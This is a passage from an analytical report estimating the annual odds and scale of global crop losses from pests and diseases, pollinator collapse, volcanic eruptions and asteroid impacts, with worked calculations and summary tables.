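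Chai and colleagues also divided the world into 15 zones in which epidemics occur largely independently. Suppose the zones grow equal amounts of wheat and a severe epidemic destroys a third of a zone's crop. Removing 29 percent of the world's wheat would then take severe epidemics in 13 of the 15 zones in the same year. If each zone had a 5 percent chance of one, the chance of this happening would be practically zero. The simulation is good evidence about ordinary disease. But because it assumes that epidemics in different zones are largely independent, it provides almost no evidence about the risk of a worldwide epidemic from a strain that overcomes the same resistance gene everywhere.

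If no resistant variety were ready, recovery would be slow. Chai and colleagues allow ten years for research on rust resistance to reach farmers. Once a variety existed, its seed would still have to be multiplied. Sowing the world's wheat takes about 30 million tonnes of seed, and each tonne sown yields roughly 25 tonnes. Starting with a thousand tonnes of resistant seed and saving the entire harvest for seed each time, farmers would need three to four harvests to replant the whole crop. They could switch to barley or another crop sooner, and spray where fungicides worked, so the worst of the shortage would probably last one to three years.

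Preparation is cheap by comparison. Public research on all wheat pests and diseases cost about $185 million a year between 1980 and 2015, in 2018 dollars. Chai and colleagues calculate that spending $350 million to $974 million a year on research into the five fungal diseases alone would pay for itself.

### Whether the risk is growing

Juroszek and colleagues reviewed 143 modelling studies in 2022 and found that more than 60 percent projected higher risks of crop infection in a warmer climate, though the results varied widely from place to place. Chaloner and colleagues found in 2021 that the risk from 80 pathogens rises in many of the regions, mainly at higher latitudes, where warming should improve yields.

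Changes in farming may affect crop disease as much as the weather does. *The dual role of azoles* argues that growing one crop over large areas makes it more vulnerable to fungi, both in the field and in storage. Heavy use of azoles, fungicides that doctors also use to treat human infections, favours resistant fungi. International trade carries organisms into places whose crops have never been exposed to them. According to Popular Science's *Plant pandemics are on the rise*, countries have a reason to conceal outbreaks because the news could hurt their exports.

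These are good reasons to expect larger losses in a normal year, but weaker reasons to expect a sudden global shock. Fungi in different countries usually evolve resistance at different times, so a fungicide fails region by region and farmers have some warning. Total losses also appear to have changed little between 2001–2003 and the 2016–17 survey. Jehn and colleagues (2026) also conclude that pests do great damage, but that the damage does not vary greatly from year to year. A warmer climate could change this if it allowed one disease to spread into several major wheat or maize regions at about the same time.

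### The super pest and the super weed

Early lists of food catastrophes included threats much worse than any of these epidemics. In *Feeding Everyone*, Denkenberger and Pearce (2015) listed a super weed, an extirpating crop pathogen (one that wipes out a crop), a super bacterium and a super crop pest, alongside nuclear winter and an asteroid or comet impact. Their 2016 paper again listed a super pest or pathogen among the possible causes of a 10 percent shortfall, but their total for annual risk included only eruptions, nuclear war, abrupt climate change and extreme weather. They wrote that the total could be 3 percent a year or more if the unquantified risks were significant.

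The fall armyworm, a caterpillar native to the Americas, is the nearest thing to a real test of the super pest. It eats maize, rice and many other plants, and the adult moths can fly hundreds of kilometres. It reached West Africa in 2016, India in 2018, China by early 2019 and Australia in 2020. EFSA, the European Union's food safety agency, asked experts how much yield it would take from various crops. Their median was 7.8 percent for grain maize and 7.2 percent for rice. If the insect had appeared in every maize and rice field in the world at once and done that much damage, the loss would have been

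0.275 × 7.8% + 0.12 × 7.2% = 3.0%

of crop calories. At the 75th percentile of the experts' estimates, 13.7 percent for maize and 11.4 for rice, the total is 5.1 percent. So a pest of this kind could in principle cross the threshold, but only if it were new everywhere in the same year. In fact the Americas, which grow about half of the world's maize, already lived with the armyworm, and it took about four years to cross Africa and Asia. World maize output kept growing, though farmers in sub-Saharan Africa now lose about 6 percent of their maize to it.

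A super weed that survived every herbicide is a less plausible cause of sudden loss. Weeds compete well because they tolerate a wide range of conditions and evolve quickly, while breeders have selected crops to be uniform. Such a weed would be costly, since American farmers treat 71 percent of their wheat area with herbicides. But most weeds spread by seed from field to field over years, and farmers can respond by ploughing, hoeing or changing crops. Costs would therefore rise and yields fall over a decade or more. There is also no sign of a bacterium that could destroy a staple crop worldwide. Bacterial blight, the worst bacterial disease of rice in the survey, is a chronic problem that destroys 8.5 percent of the crop on the plains of northern India and its neighbours.

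No published evidence supports a specific probability for any of these "super" organisms. ALLFED considers a global disaster of this kind unlikely unless someone caused it deliberately. The historical record may understate the risk, partly because natural outbreaks provide little evidence about deliberate ones.

### The estimate for the comparison

The harvest record contains no year since 1961 in which a pest or disease removed 5 percent of the world's crop calories. Sixty-three years without such an event rule out only rates above about 6 percent a year, so the estimate has to rely on near misses. Since 1970 there have been four outbreaks that might have become global disasters: the American maize blight, wheat blast, Ug99 and the fall armyworm. That is about one every 14 years, and the worst of them caused a third of the loss needed. If one outbreak in 100 went far enough, the chance would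 be

(1 / 14) × (1 / 100) = 0.07%

a year. The one in 100 is a guess, and the upper end of the range leaves some room for deliberate release.

| Measure | Crop pests, diseases and weeds |
|---|---|
| Chance per year of losing more than 5% | About 0.07% (plausible range 0.01 to 0.5%) |
| Share of production lost in the worst year | 5 to 10% if an epidemic crosses the threshold, under 2% in the worst modern case |
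| Duration | One to three years, with somewhat higher losses afterwards |
| Strength of the evidence | Strong that pests rarely cause sudden global losses, weak for the chance and size of an exception |

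## The loss of pollinators

Bees, flies and other animals carry the pollen that most fruits, many vegetables and several oilseeds need to set fruit or seed. Grains do not need animal pollinators, because wind carries the pollen of maize and rye, and wheat and rice mostly pollinate themselves. Losing every pollinator would be a disaster for diets and wild plants, but it would remove only about 5 percent of the world's crop calories. Whether the loss would exceed this report's five percent threshold depends on the unit of measurement and on a few uncertain figures for oilseeds.

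### How much of a harvest depends on pollinators

Klein, Vaissière and colleagues (2006), in *Importance of pollinators in changing landscapes for world crops*, found that animal pollination raises the output of 87 leading food crops but not of 28 others. The 28 include the cereals and sugar cane, so they supply 60 percent of production by weight. The 87 supply 35 percent, and the team could not classify the remaining 5 percent.

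The 35 percent greatly overstates what pollinators produce. About 15 points of it come from crops such as potatoes and cassava, which people grow for their roots, stems or leaves and which need pollinators only for seed or for breeding new varieties. Most of the other crops would still yield something without insects. The **dependence ratio** is the share of a crop's yield that disappears when no animal visits the flowers:

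*D* = 1 − (yield without pollinators / yield with pollinators).

If a branch under a net that keeps out pollinators bears 40 apples and a similar open branch bears 100, the loss without pollinators is 60 percent. Pollinators are essential for 13 crops, including cocoa, watermelon and Brazil nuts, which lose at least 90 percent of their output without them. Another 30 crops lose 40 to 90 percent, 27 lose 10 to 40 percent, and 21 lose less than 10 percent.

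An open branch is an imperfect benchmark because its flowers may already get too few visits. *Animal-pollinated crops and cultivars* (Siopa, Carvalheiro and colleagues, 2024) therefore also used hand-pollinated flowers as a benchmark. This raised the ratios by about 5 percent on average across 170 studies. Other experiments give ratios that are too high for a whole field because researchers pollinate only a few flowers on a plant, and the plant sends more of its nutrients to those fruits.

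### A total loss in tonnes and in calories

To estimate the effect on the whole harvest, multiply each crop's share of production by its dependence ratio and add up the results:

total loss = Σ (share of production × *D*).

The table applies this to calories. The shares are rough estimates from recent world harvests and typical energy contents. The ratios for individual crops come from the compilation by Siopa's team, as reported in *The economic, agricultural, and food security repercussions of a wild pollinator collapse* (Feuerbacher, Kempen and colleagues, 2025). The 7 percent for the last group is a guess.

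| Crop | Share of world crop calories | Dependence ratio | Calories lost, as a share of the world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize, wheat, rice and other cereals | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Soya beans | 9% | 19% | 1.7% |
| Rapeseed | 3% | 27% | 0.8% |
| Sunflower | 1.5% | 54% | 0.8% |
| Apples, pears and peaches | 0.4% | 67% | 0.3% |
| Almonds | 0.1% | 61% | 0.1% |
| Everything else (sugar, roots, palm oil, vegetables, other fruit) | 22% | About 7% | 1.5% |
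| **Total** | **100%** | | **5.2%** |

Almond growers would lose most of their crop, but this would barely change the total. Soya beans have a low ratio but account for a third of the loss, because farmers grow so many of them. They also account for much of the uncertainty. Soya flowers can pollinate themselves, and the range that Feuerbacher and colleagues give for soya losses is consistent with a ratio of about 4 to 33 percent. Varying only the soya ratio within that range would put the world total between 3.9 and 6.5 percent.

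The result is similar when production is measured by weight. Aizen, Garibaldi and colleagues (2009), in *How much does agriculture depend on pollinators?*, applied pollinator-dependence classes to FAO records for 87 crops from 1961 to 2006 and found that a complete loss of pollinators would cut total production by 3 to 8 percent. Lists of food catastrophes sometimes group the loss of all bees with events that destroy about 10 percent of production, which is above that range.

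Measuring the loss in money gives a much larger figure, because fruit, nuts, coffee and cocoa cost far more per calorie than grain. In Brazil, crops that need no pollinators produce more food by weight, mainly because of sugar cane, but crops that benefit from pollinators account for 68 percent of the value of the major food crops, according to *Effects of a Possible Pollinator Crisis on Food Crop Production in Brazil* (Novais, Nunes and colleagues, 2016).

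All these totals leave out seed. Carrot plants can grow roots without insects but may need them to produce seed for the next crop. Krumbe, Melder and Feuerbacher found in *The Role of Pollination Services in Seed Production* that 35 of the 47 crops they reviewed would lose at least 40 percent of their seed yield without pollinators. These losses would appear a season or more later, once seed stores ran down, and would mostly affect vegetables and forage plants such as clover. They would probably be easier to prevent than losses of food, because seed growers use little land and can pollinate by hand in greenhouses.

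### Vitamins, minerals and early deaths

Counting only calories misses most of the damage from losing pollinators. For *Pollinators support the nutrition and income of vulnerable communities* (2026), Timberlake, Sapkota and colleagues recorded the diets of 776 people in ten farming villages in Nepal for a year, and surveyed the insects visiting their crops every two weeks during the flowering season. Crops that benefit from pollinators made up only 18 percent of the food by weight, but supplied 67 percent of the vitamin A and 68 percent of the folate. The villagers got most of their energy from foods that are largely imported, such as rice and vegetable oil.

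The team then simulated the loss of all local pollinators. Intake of vitamin A fell by 21 percent, folate by 19 percent, and vitamin C and calcium by 14 percent each. Farm income fell by 44 percent, mainly because of smaller harvests of apples and beans, though the effect varied widely between households. Many of the villagers were already badly nourished, with only 3 percent likely to be getting enough vitamin A.

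The effect of pollinator loss on nutrition depends heavily on what people eat. In *Do Pollinators Contribute to Nutritional Health?*, Ellis, Myers and Ricketts (2015) combined data on diets in four developing countries with estimates of how much each crop's yield depends on pollinators. They estimated that removing pollinators would put between 0 and 56 percent of people newly at risk of a deficiency, depending on the population and the nutrient.

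Poor pollination probably shortens many lives already. *Pollinator Deficits, Food Consumption, and Consequences for Human Health* (Smith, Mueller and colleagues, 2022) estimated how far yields fall short of what each climate allows and how much of the gap is due to too few pollinators. It then used an economic model to predict how diets would change if that part of the gap closed, and a health model to predict the effect on deaths. It concluded that the world loses 3 to 5 percent of its fruit, vegetables and nuts to inadequate pollination, and that this causes about 427,000 early deaths a year (range 86,000 to 691,000). Poorer countries lose more of the food, but more of the deaths occur in middle- and high-income countries, where diet-related diseases are more common.

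A total loss of pollinators would remove several times as much of these foods, so it would probably cause more than a million early deaths a year even if everyone had enough calories. Shipments of grain would not prevent these deaths.

### The extra land

Farmers could make up a loss by planting more. If a crop loses a fraction *D* of its yield, growing the same amount takes extra land equal to *D* / (1 − *D*) of its current area. A crop that loses 5 percent needs about 5 percent more land, one that loses 25 percent needs a third more, and one that loses 95 percent needs an additional 19 times its current area. Cocoa grows on about 12 million hectares, so making up a 95 percent loss would take another 228 million, or about a seventh of the world's cropland.

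This explains why Aizen and colleagues found that replacing every crop would require a percentage increase in farmland several times larger than the percentage loss of production. The increase was greatest in developing countries, which have two-thirds of the world's cropland. But farmers would not clear that much land to replace crops like cocoa. Replacing the lost calories would take only about 8 percent more grain, since cereals supply 64 percent of total calories. The land estimate is therefore a better measure of the pressure on forests than of the risk of hunger.

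### Losing the wild insects of one continent

A partial loss is more plausible, and economists model it by splitting the dependence ratio between wild insects and managed ones, mainly honeybees. Feuerbacher and colleagues simulated a collapse of wild pollinators across Europe by 2030, with beekeepers' hives unaffected. For each crop,

yield loss = *D* × share of pollination by wild insects.

Rapeseed has a pollinator dependence ratio of 27 percent, and wild insects do about 60 percent of its pollination, so losing them reduces its yield by 16 percent. Sunflower depends on pollinators twice as heavily, but honeybees do most of its pollination, so its yield falls by only 8 percent.

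Europe's average crop yield fell by 7.8 percent in the simulation. Output of the crops that need pollinators fell by 15.5 percent and their prices rose by 18.6 percent. As a result, many farmers earned more at consumers' expense. The European Union went from being a net exporter of fruit and vegetables to a net importer, and vitamin A in its food supply fell by 3.7 percent. World crop production fell by only 0.3 percent, partly because farmers elsewhere planted more.

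The team cites evidence that wild and managed pollinators contribute about equally worldwide. If so, losing wild pollinators on every continent would remove roughly half of the 5.2 percent, or 2.6 percent of crop calories. The loss would exceed 5 percent only if honeybees disappeared too.

The relation between insect numbers and yield is uncertain. Half the insects could vanish without much effect where flowers get more visits than they need, but if visits are already too few, any further decline cuts the harvest. The study *Insufficient pollinator visitation often limits yield in crop systems worldwide* provides evidence that many fields already get too few visits.

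### Declines in wild insects and managed hives

Long-term counts of wild pollinators are scarce, even in Europe. Feuerbacher and colleagues collected studies, some covering insects in general, that show declines of 0.8 to 14.1 percent a year, averaging 5.8 percent. A 90 percent fall would take about 39 years at the average rate, 15 at the fastest and nearly 300 at the slowest. The team considers a collapse by 2030 unlikely but not impossible.

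Fewer insects do not always mean less pollination. *Pollinator declines* (Bartomeus and Winfree, 2013) found that the bee species doing most of the crop pollination in north-eastern North America were not among those in decline and seemed to thrive near people. Older records of world yields also show no sign of a pollination shortage. Between 1961 and 2006, yields of crops that benefit from pollinators grew about as fast as those of other crops, at roughly 1.5 percent a year.

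Managed honeybees are vulnerable because they belong mostly to one species, and parasitic mites, disease and pesticides kill many colonies every year. But beekeepers can split a surviving colony in two, and FAO's count of the world's hives has roughly doubled since 1961, to about 100 million. Demand for pollination has grown quickly too. *Exploring Climate-Driven Mismatches Between Pollinator-Dependent Crops and Honeybees in Asia* cites an estimate for China that crops need three times as many colonies as beekeepers have. China's fruit harvests have nevertheless grown greatly, so either wild insects and hand pollination fill much of the gap or the estimate of need is too high.

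Nobody has published a probability for the loss of all pollinators, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because it has no precedent and pollinators include thousands of species with different diets, habitats and diseases. A parasite that wiped out honeybees would probably spare most flies, and managed honeybees would survive habitat loss that starved wild bees. ALLFED includes rapid pollinator loss among the agronomic disasters that it considers unlikely to become global by accident. An event severe enough to kill all these species at once, such as a large asteroid impact, would also destroy crops directly.

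A rough upper limit comes from treating the two halves separately. Suppose that a worldwide collapse of honeybees and a worldwide collapse of wild pollinators each had a 0.1 percent chance of starting in any year, which is generous. If they were independent, the chance that both began within ten years of each other would be

0.001 × 0.001 × 20 = 0.00002,

or 0.002 percent a year. A shared cause, such as a new and very persistent insecticide, would raise it.

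### Would farmers change crops or pollinate by hand?

The dependence ratios come from experiments in which nobody tries to replace the missing insects. Farmers would try to make up the loss, and they could probably replace the calories. A hectare of maize yields about twice the calories of a hectare of soya beans, so planting maize on roughly half of the world's soya land would replace all the lost calories, though animals would lose much of the protein in their feed. Rapeseed and sunflower growers could switch to cereals at the next sowing. They could also look for varieties that need insects less, since Siopa and colleagues found that dependence varies widely within a single crop.

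Adaptation also makes a gradual loss much less dangerous. By the formula used for an AMOC collapse, if a 5.2 percent loss were spread over 39 years and farmers took five years to replace each part of it, the production shortfall would peak at about 0.7 percent. If the loss took 15 years, the peak would be 1.7 percent. A sudden loss would be more dangerous because one season's crops would already be planted.

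Hand pollination works for some valuable crops. Vanilla growers already rely on it, and it could save some apples, melons and cocoa at some expense. It is too slow for oilseeds, which account for most of the lost calories. If a square metre of rapeseed has 3,000 flowers, a hectare has 30 million, and a worker who pollinated one flower a second for eight hours a day would need about 1,000 days to finish it, for roughly half a tonne of seed.

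Extra hives are more practical if only the wild insects disappear. Feuerbacher and colleagues calculate that nearly doubling Europe's 25 million honeybee colonies would cost €2.1 billion to €3.6 billion a year, compared with worldwide losses of €34 billion from the collapse. They offer the figure only as an illustration, because honeybees are poor substitutes for wild species on some crops.

The objection is much weaker for nutrients. Switching from fruit to maize replaces calories but not vitamin A, new orchards take years to bear, and hand-pollinated fruit would cost more than many poor families could pay. Adaptation would therefore prevent most of the hunger but fewer of the deaths from poor diets.

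### The estimate for the comparison

| Measure | The loss of pollinators |
|---|---|
| Chance per year of losing more than 5% | Probably below 0.01%, with no published estimate |
| Share of production lost in the worst year | About 5% of calories if all pollinators vanish suddenly (plausible range 3 to 8%), 2 to 3% if only wild ones do |
| Duration | One to three years for calories, a decade or more for fruit and nuts |
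| Strength of the evidence | Strong that cereals do not need pollinators, moderate for the size of a total loss, weak for its likelihood |

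## Asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions

Large volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts throw fine particles into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. The particles dim sunlight, which slows the growth of nearly all plants in the same season, whereas a crop disease attacks one kind. Soot from cities burning after a nuclear war would have the same effect. An eruption strong enough to cut world harvests by 5 percent probably happens about once in a thousand years. An asteroid that could do so hits land a few hundred times less often.

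### From particles in the air to a smaller harvest

1. **The particles rise above the rain.** Rain washes dust and ash out of the lower air within days or weeks. The stratosphere has almost no rain, so very fine particles can stay there for a year or more while winds spread them around the globe. Eruptions supply mainly sulphur dioxide, a gas that reacts with water vapour to form droplets of sulphuric acid. An asteroid supplies rock that the impact turns to vapour and that then condenses into dust.
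2. **They block sunlight.** The acid droplets reflect light back to space. Dust also absorbs some of it, which heats the stratosphere and leaves the ground darker.
3. **The land cools.** Continents cool faster than oceans because water stores more heat. Büntgen (2026) describes summers that stay cool for several years across the northern continents, where most grain grows, although northern winters can turn milder.
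4. **Rainfall declines.** A cooler ocean evaporates less water. The tropical rain belt can also shift and weaken the monsoons, as it would after an AMOC collapse.
5. **The growing season shortens.** Frosts end later in spring and return earlier in autumn, and crops ripen more slowly in between.

Slow ripening can do more damage than the cold itself. A maize plant ripens once it has accumulated a certain amount of warmth, which agronomists measure in degree-days above about 10 °C. Suppose a variety needs 1,400 degree-days. In a summer that averages 20 °C, it accumulates 10 a day and ripens in 140 days. If the summer is 2 °C cooler, it accumulates 8 a day and needs 175 days. Where frost usually comes 160 days after planting, the crop would ripen in time in the warmer summer but not in the cooler one. The same 2 °C of cooling would do little harm in a region with a long, hot summer, and might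 even help.

### Why sulphur matters more than size

Volcanologists rank eruptions by magnitude, with each step up the scale meaning ten times as much erupted material. Tambora in Indonesia had a magnitude of 7 in 1815, Taupo in New Zealand reached 8 about 26,000 years ago, and Toba in Indonesia reached 9 about 74,000 years ago. Magnitude is a poor guide to cooling because most of the erupted material is rock and ash that soon falls to the ground. Cassidy and Mani, who study volcanic risk, note that Toba erupted more than 100 times as much material as Samalas, also in Indonesia, did in 1257. Yet the two probably released amounts of sulphur of the same order. Cooling also depends on the volcano's latitude, the season and the height of the plume.

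Each extra tonne of sulphur has less effect, because droplets in a crowded cloud collide and merge, and large droplets fall sooner and reflect less light per tonne. Lin, Svensson and colleagues (2022), in *Magnitude, frequency and climate forcing of global volcanism during the last glacial*, used sulphate in polar ice to estimate the effects of ancient eruptions. They estimated that an eruption that left 168 million tonnes of particles in the stratosphere reduced the energy reaching the Earth by 9.2 watts per square metre, and one that left 545 million tonnes reduced it by 15.0. The larger eruption therefore left more than three times the particles but had only 1.6 times the effect.

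In the simulations of *Radiative forcing by super-volcano eruptions* (2024), both the energy loss and the cooling levelled off for the largest eruptions. The level they reach is uncertain because nobody has measured the droplets from a magnitude 8 eruption. Younger, a science writer, describes simulations that tried a range of droplet sizes. In some, a super-eruption cooled the planet little more than the largest modern eruptions did. The 1991 eruption of Pinatubo, in the Philippines, cooled the planet by about half a degree for two years.

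This makes magnitude 7 eruptions more important for food than larger but rarer ones. *Volcanic winters have happened before*, a risk estimate published on an online forum, attributes most of the expected damage from volcanic cooling to events that cool the land by 1 to 4 °C.

### Tambora and the failed harvests of 1816

Tambora erupted on the island of Sumbawa on 10 April 1815 and put about 60 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. According to *The amplifying influence of increased ocean stratification*, up to 105,000 people died as a result. In 1816, later called the "year without a summer", north-eastern North America and central and western Europe had an unusually cold summer, and South-East Asia had less summer rain.

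After Tambora erupted in 1815, harvests were poor, grain prices soared, and hunger and epidemics spread in parts of Europe, the United States and China, according to *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* This was Europe's last major famine of the old kind, in which a failed harvest left whole regions short of food. In *Simulating crop yield losses in Switzerland*, Flückiger, Brönnimann and colleagues (2017) attribute only part of the bad weather in central Europe to the eruption and note that economic conditions were already poor. The Napoleonic Wars had ended only in 1815.

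Scientists disagree about how much Tambora cooled the land. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* cites an estimate that global land cooled by 1.9 ± 0.2 °C in 1816. McGraw and Polvani (2025), in *Do Climate Models Support Claims of Volcanic Global Catastrophes?*, argue for a smaller effect. They compared climate simulations with three tree-ring records of northern summer temperatures, which mostly show cooling of 1 °C or less after the three largest eruptions of the past thousand years. One record shows 1.7 °C of cooling in 1816, but 1 °C of that predated Tambora's eruption, probably because the trees were still recovering from an eruption in 1809.

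McGraw and Polvani also doubt that Tambora caused some of the disasters historians have linked to it. The first cholera pandemic, for example, supposedly began with a drought that the eruption caused in Bengal, but weather records from the time show a normal monsoon.

### What a repeat would do to harvests now

Farming has changed completely since 1816, so researchers have estimated the effects of a modern Tambora in several indirect ways.

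Puma, Chon and Wada (2015), in *Exploring the potential impacts of historic volcanic eruptions*, mapped the countries that had crop failures after seven past eruption episodes and added up what those countries grow today. The largest total was for the 1783 eruption of Laki in Iceland. The affected countries now grow enough wheat, maize, rice and soya to feed 2.9 billion people for a year, very roughly 30 percent of the world's crop calories at the 2005 harvests the team used. This is the amount at risk, not the expected loss. If 10 percent of it failed, the world would lose about 3 percent of its crop calories, and about a sixth would have to fail for the loss to reach 5 percent.

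Cassidy and Mani draw on a simulation of a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, whose effects on climate they consider typical of an eruption like Samalas. In the simulation, soot cooled the planet by 1.8 °C for five years, rainfall fell by 8 percent, and world crop production fell by 11 percent, or about 6 percent for each degree of global cooling. Production north of 30° N fell by 20 to 50 percent.

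Tambora probably cooled the planet by an average of 0.6 to 1 °C. The lower figure follows from the tree rings, because in most simulations land outside the northern mid-latitudes cools about half as much as land within them, and oceans cool less than land. The higher figure fits the estimate of 1.9 °C over land. At a loss of 6 percent per degree of cooling, a repeat of Tambora would reduce world crop production by about 4 to 6 percent, close to the 5 percent threshold. The same rule gives a 3 percent loss for Pinatubo, which is consistent with the harvest record, since world crop calories stayed within 5 percent of trend in the following years.

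Lynam (2025), in *Global Systemic Climate Shocks and Their Impacts on the International Food System*, simulated the weather after a modern eruption on the scale of Tambora and used statistical models to estimate crop yields. Maize and rice have the largest losses, reaching 80 and 60 percent, respectively, of the worst on record. Losses are most consistent in tropical rice-growing regions, and East Asia has severe losses of both maize and rice. North America and Europe get slightly better harvests of maize, wheat and soya, especially between 30 and 40° N, where summers are now often too hot.

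If Lynam's percentages apply to worldwide losses, the record offers a rough check. Maize yields fell 11 percent in 1983 and rice output fell 8 percent in 2002, so the losses would be about 9 percent for maize and 5 percent for rice. Weighted by their shares of crop calories, these come to

0.275 × 9% + 0.12 × 5% = 3.1%,

before subtracting any gains in wheat and soya. This is lower than the estimate from the nuclear war simulation, but it deserves weight because a Tambora would not push the weather far outside the range that such statistical models were fitted to. When McGraw and Polvani adjusted a simulation of Samalas to match the tree rings, at most about 30 percent of the world's land had a season colder than any in the previous century. Unusual rainfall became about twice as common for two seasons and then returned to normal. Only equatorial Africa and parts of South America dried out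 consistently across models.

A warmer climate could increase the cooling from another eruption like Tambora. Warming makes the ocean's surface layer mix less with the water below, so the surface would cool faster under a dimmed sun. Faster air currents in the upper atmosphere would also spread the droplets more quickly. Cassidy and Mani cite studies in which such changes add 30 to 60 percent to the cooling. They suggest that a repeat of Samalas, which by one estimate cooled the planet by 2.5 °C, could now cool it by about 4 °C. The percentages may be right, but the 2.5 °C estimate is probably too high, because the tree rings show about 1 °C of cooling over northern land after Samalas.

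### Why the estimated odds went up

Lists of food catastrophes used to put the chance of a large eruption at about 0.1 percent a year, or about 10 percent a century. In 2022, Cassidy and Mani drew wide attention in *Nature* to an estimate about 1.6 times as high, a 1 in 6 chance this century of an eruption of magnitude 7 or more.

The old figure is close to what geologists get by counting layers of volcanic rock and ash. Erosion removes many of these layers, and others lie under the sea or beneath deposits from later eruptions, so the older an eruption is, the more likely it is to be missing from the count. The new figure comes from ice in Greenland and Antarctica, where snow traps the sulphate that falls after an eruption and each year's snow buries the last.

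Lin and colleagues searched three ice cores from Greenland and three from Antarctica, covering the period from 60,000 to 9,000 years ago. They matched the layers at the two poles, since sulphate at both ends of the Earth usually means that an eruption affected the whole globe. This gave 85 eruptions. The team estimated each one's effect on sunlight and found 69 stronger than Tambora in about 43,000 years of usable record:

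69 / 43 = 1.6 per thousand years,

or one every 625 years. Multiplying 0.16 percent a year by 100 gives 16 percent, or 1 in 6. Compounding it properly gives 15 percent, nearer 1 in 7.

| Evidence for eruptions of Tambora's size or larger | Average interval | Chance per year | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock layers found so far | 3,300 years | 0.03% | 3% |
| Rock layers, corrected for missing eruptions | 1,200 years | 0.08% | 8% |
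| Antarctic ice since the last ice age | About 1,000 years | 0.1% | 10% |
| Ice at both poles, 60,000 to 9,000 years ago | 625 years | 0.16% | 15% |
| Ice at both poles, last 2,500 years | 420 years | 0.24% | 21% |

Ice cores also show which eruptions put a lot of sulphur into the air. This is more useful than geologists' counts of eruptions that produced a lot of rock, because sulphur does most of the harm to crops.

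The ice estimate also has problems. Three standard ways of converting sulphate into lost sunlight give totals that differ by a factor of up to 2.8, though this matters less when an eruption is compared with Tambora using the same method. Sulphate from Iceland can reach Greenland through the lower air without ever entering the stratosphere, which makes some northern eruptions look stronger than they were. Large northern eruptions were also more common as the ice sheets melted, probably because the melting took weight off the volcanoes. Lin's doctoral thesis puts the chance at about 19 percent per century, and any figure from 10 to 20 percent is defensible.

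The ice contains traces of only three eruptions of Taupo's strength, or about one every 15,000 years. The true interval could be from 5,000 to 70,000 years, by the same Poisson calculation used for harvest losses.

### How large an asteroid would have to be

Small asteroids hit the Earth far more often than large ones. The dust an asteroid raises grows roughly with the cube of its diameter, so one twice as wide raises about eight times as much dust.

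Astronomers estimate impact rates by combining the number of near-Earth asteroids with the chance that each one hits. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) simulated five million such asteroids, three of which struck the Earth. It estimates that an asteroid wider than 140 metres hits about once in 11,000 years, though one hit more or fewer in the simulation would have changed the rate by a third. Other recent estimates are closer to once in 25,000 years. For asteroids wider than a kilometre, *NEOMOD 3* (2024) estimates one impact every 570,000 to 660,000 years.

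The table's impact rates for sizes between these assume a smooth power law, which agrees with the IBS Center for Climate Physics estimate of one hit per 100,000 to 200,000 years for medium-sized asteroids. The dust and cooling figures for 465 and 739 metres come from the simulation described below. The other dust figures follow from the cube rule, and the cooling at 370 metres assumes that half the dust causes half the cooling.

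| Diameter | Average interval between impacts | Dust (million tonnes) | Peak global cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 m | 11,000–25,000 years | About 3 | Too small to matter |
| 370 m | 80,000–120,000 years | About 50 | About 0.8 °C |
| 465 m | 130,000–180,000 years | 100 | 1.6 °C |
| 739 m | 340,000–380,000 years | 400 | 4.0 °C |
| 1 km | 570,000–660,000 years | Up to 1,000 | More than 4 °C |

If each degree of cooling cuts production by 6 percent, a 5 percent loss takes about 0.8 °C of cooling, which would require an asteroid about 370 metres wide. This estimate uses upper limits for the amount of dust raised, so the asteroid may need to be larger. Asteroids at least this wide hit Earth about once in 100,000 years, but seven in ten would fall in the ocean, where they would raise water vapour and tsunamis instead of dust. One therefore hits land about once in 330,000 years.

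### The simulation of a Bennu-sized impact

The best evidence for the effect of a medium-sized asteroid comes from *Climatic and ecological responses to Bennu-type asteroid collisions* (Dai and Timmermann, 2025). Bennu is an asteroid about 500 metres wide with a 1 in 2,700 chance of hitting the Earth in September 2182. Dai and Timmermann used a climate model that includes the ocean, the chemistry of the upper atmosphere, wild plants, plankton and eight kinds of crop. They added 100, 200, 300 or 400 million tonnes of dust on 1 January, centred 50 kilometres up. They ran the model for four simulated years and compared each run with one without dust.

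About 90 percent of the dust stayed in the atmosphere for almost a year, and less than 10 percent remained after two. With 400 million tonnes of dust, sunlight absorbed at the surface fell by as much as 28 percent. Global rainfall dropped by up to 15 percent, and large areas of land lost 30 to 60 percent of their rain. The ozone layer thinned by 32 percent. The planet's temperature recovered to within a degree of normal after two years but was still below normal after four.

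Plant growth on land fell by up to 36 percent in the first northern summer. The loss was concentrated in the north, while plants in eastern Australia and much of South America later grew more than usual. Total crop yields fell by about 50 percent in late spring and early summer, mainly because of losses in East Asia, and rose in autumn because of gains in western Europe. The loss over the whole year would be smaller than the seasonal low of 50 percent. The rule of 6 percent per degree would give a loss of about 24 percent for a cooling of 4 °C.

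Plankton recovered much faster, because iron in the dust fertilised parts of the ocean that normally lack it, producing large blooms from the second year on. Dai and Timmermann suggest that these blooms could ease a food shortage, but people eat fish rather than plankton, and fishing fleets would need time and fuel to find the fish that fed on them.

Other choices in the simulation could make its estimate of the loss too high or too low. It left out soot from fires and sulphur from the rock at the impact site, both of which would make the cooling deeper and longer. It also spread the dust over half the planet at the start, which might be too wide an area for an asteroid less than a kilometre across. The model became unstable above 500 million tonnes of dust, so it can't be used for larger impacts. Most runs used the climate of 1850, but a test with the climate of 2010 gave similar relative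 changes. The same amount of dust did somewhat less harm in a June impact than in a January one.

### What telescopes can rule out

An asteroid's orbit is predictable. Once astronomers have tracked one for long enough, they can work out whether it could hit the Earth in the next century, and for nearly all of them the answer is no. The remaining danger comes from the asteroids they have not found:

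remaining risk = impact rate × share not yet found.

The search shows that most known asteroids will miss Earth during the period that matters to people alive now, though it does not change how often asteroids hit over millions of years.

Astronomers have found about 47 percent of the near-Earth asteroids wider than 140 metres, but only 26 to 34 percent of those wider than about 100 metres, according to *A Near-Earth Object Model Calibrated to Earth Impactors* (2025). Larger asteroids are brighter and easier to find. If surveys have found 80 percent of those wider than 370 metres, which is my guess from the trend, the yearly risk of a land impact falls from 1 in 330,000 to about 1 in 1.7 million. Comets from the outer solar system add a little to the risk because they can appear with only months of warning. Finding an asteroid early also gives governments time to deflect it or store food.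 They would have a century and a half if Bennu were on course to hit Earth in 2182.

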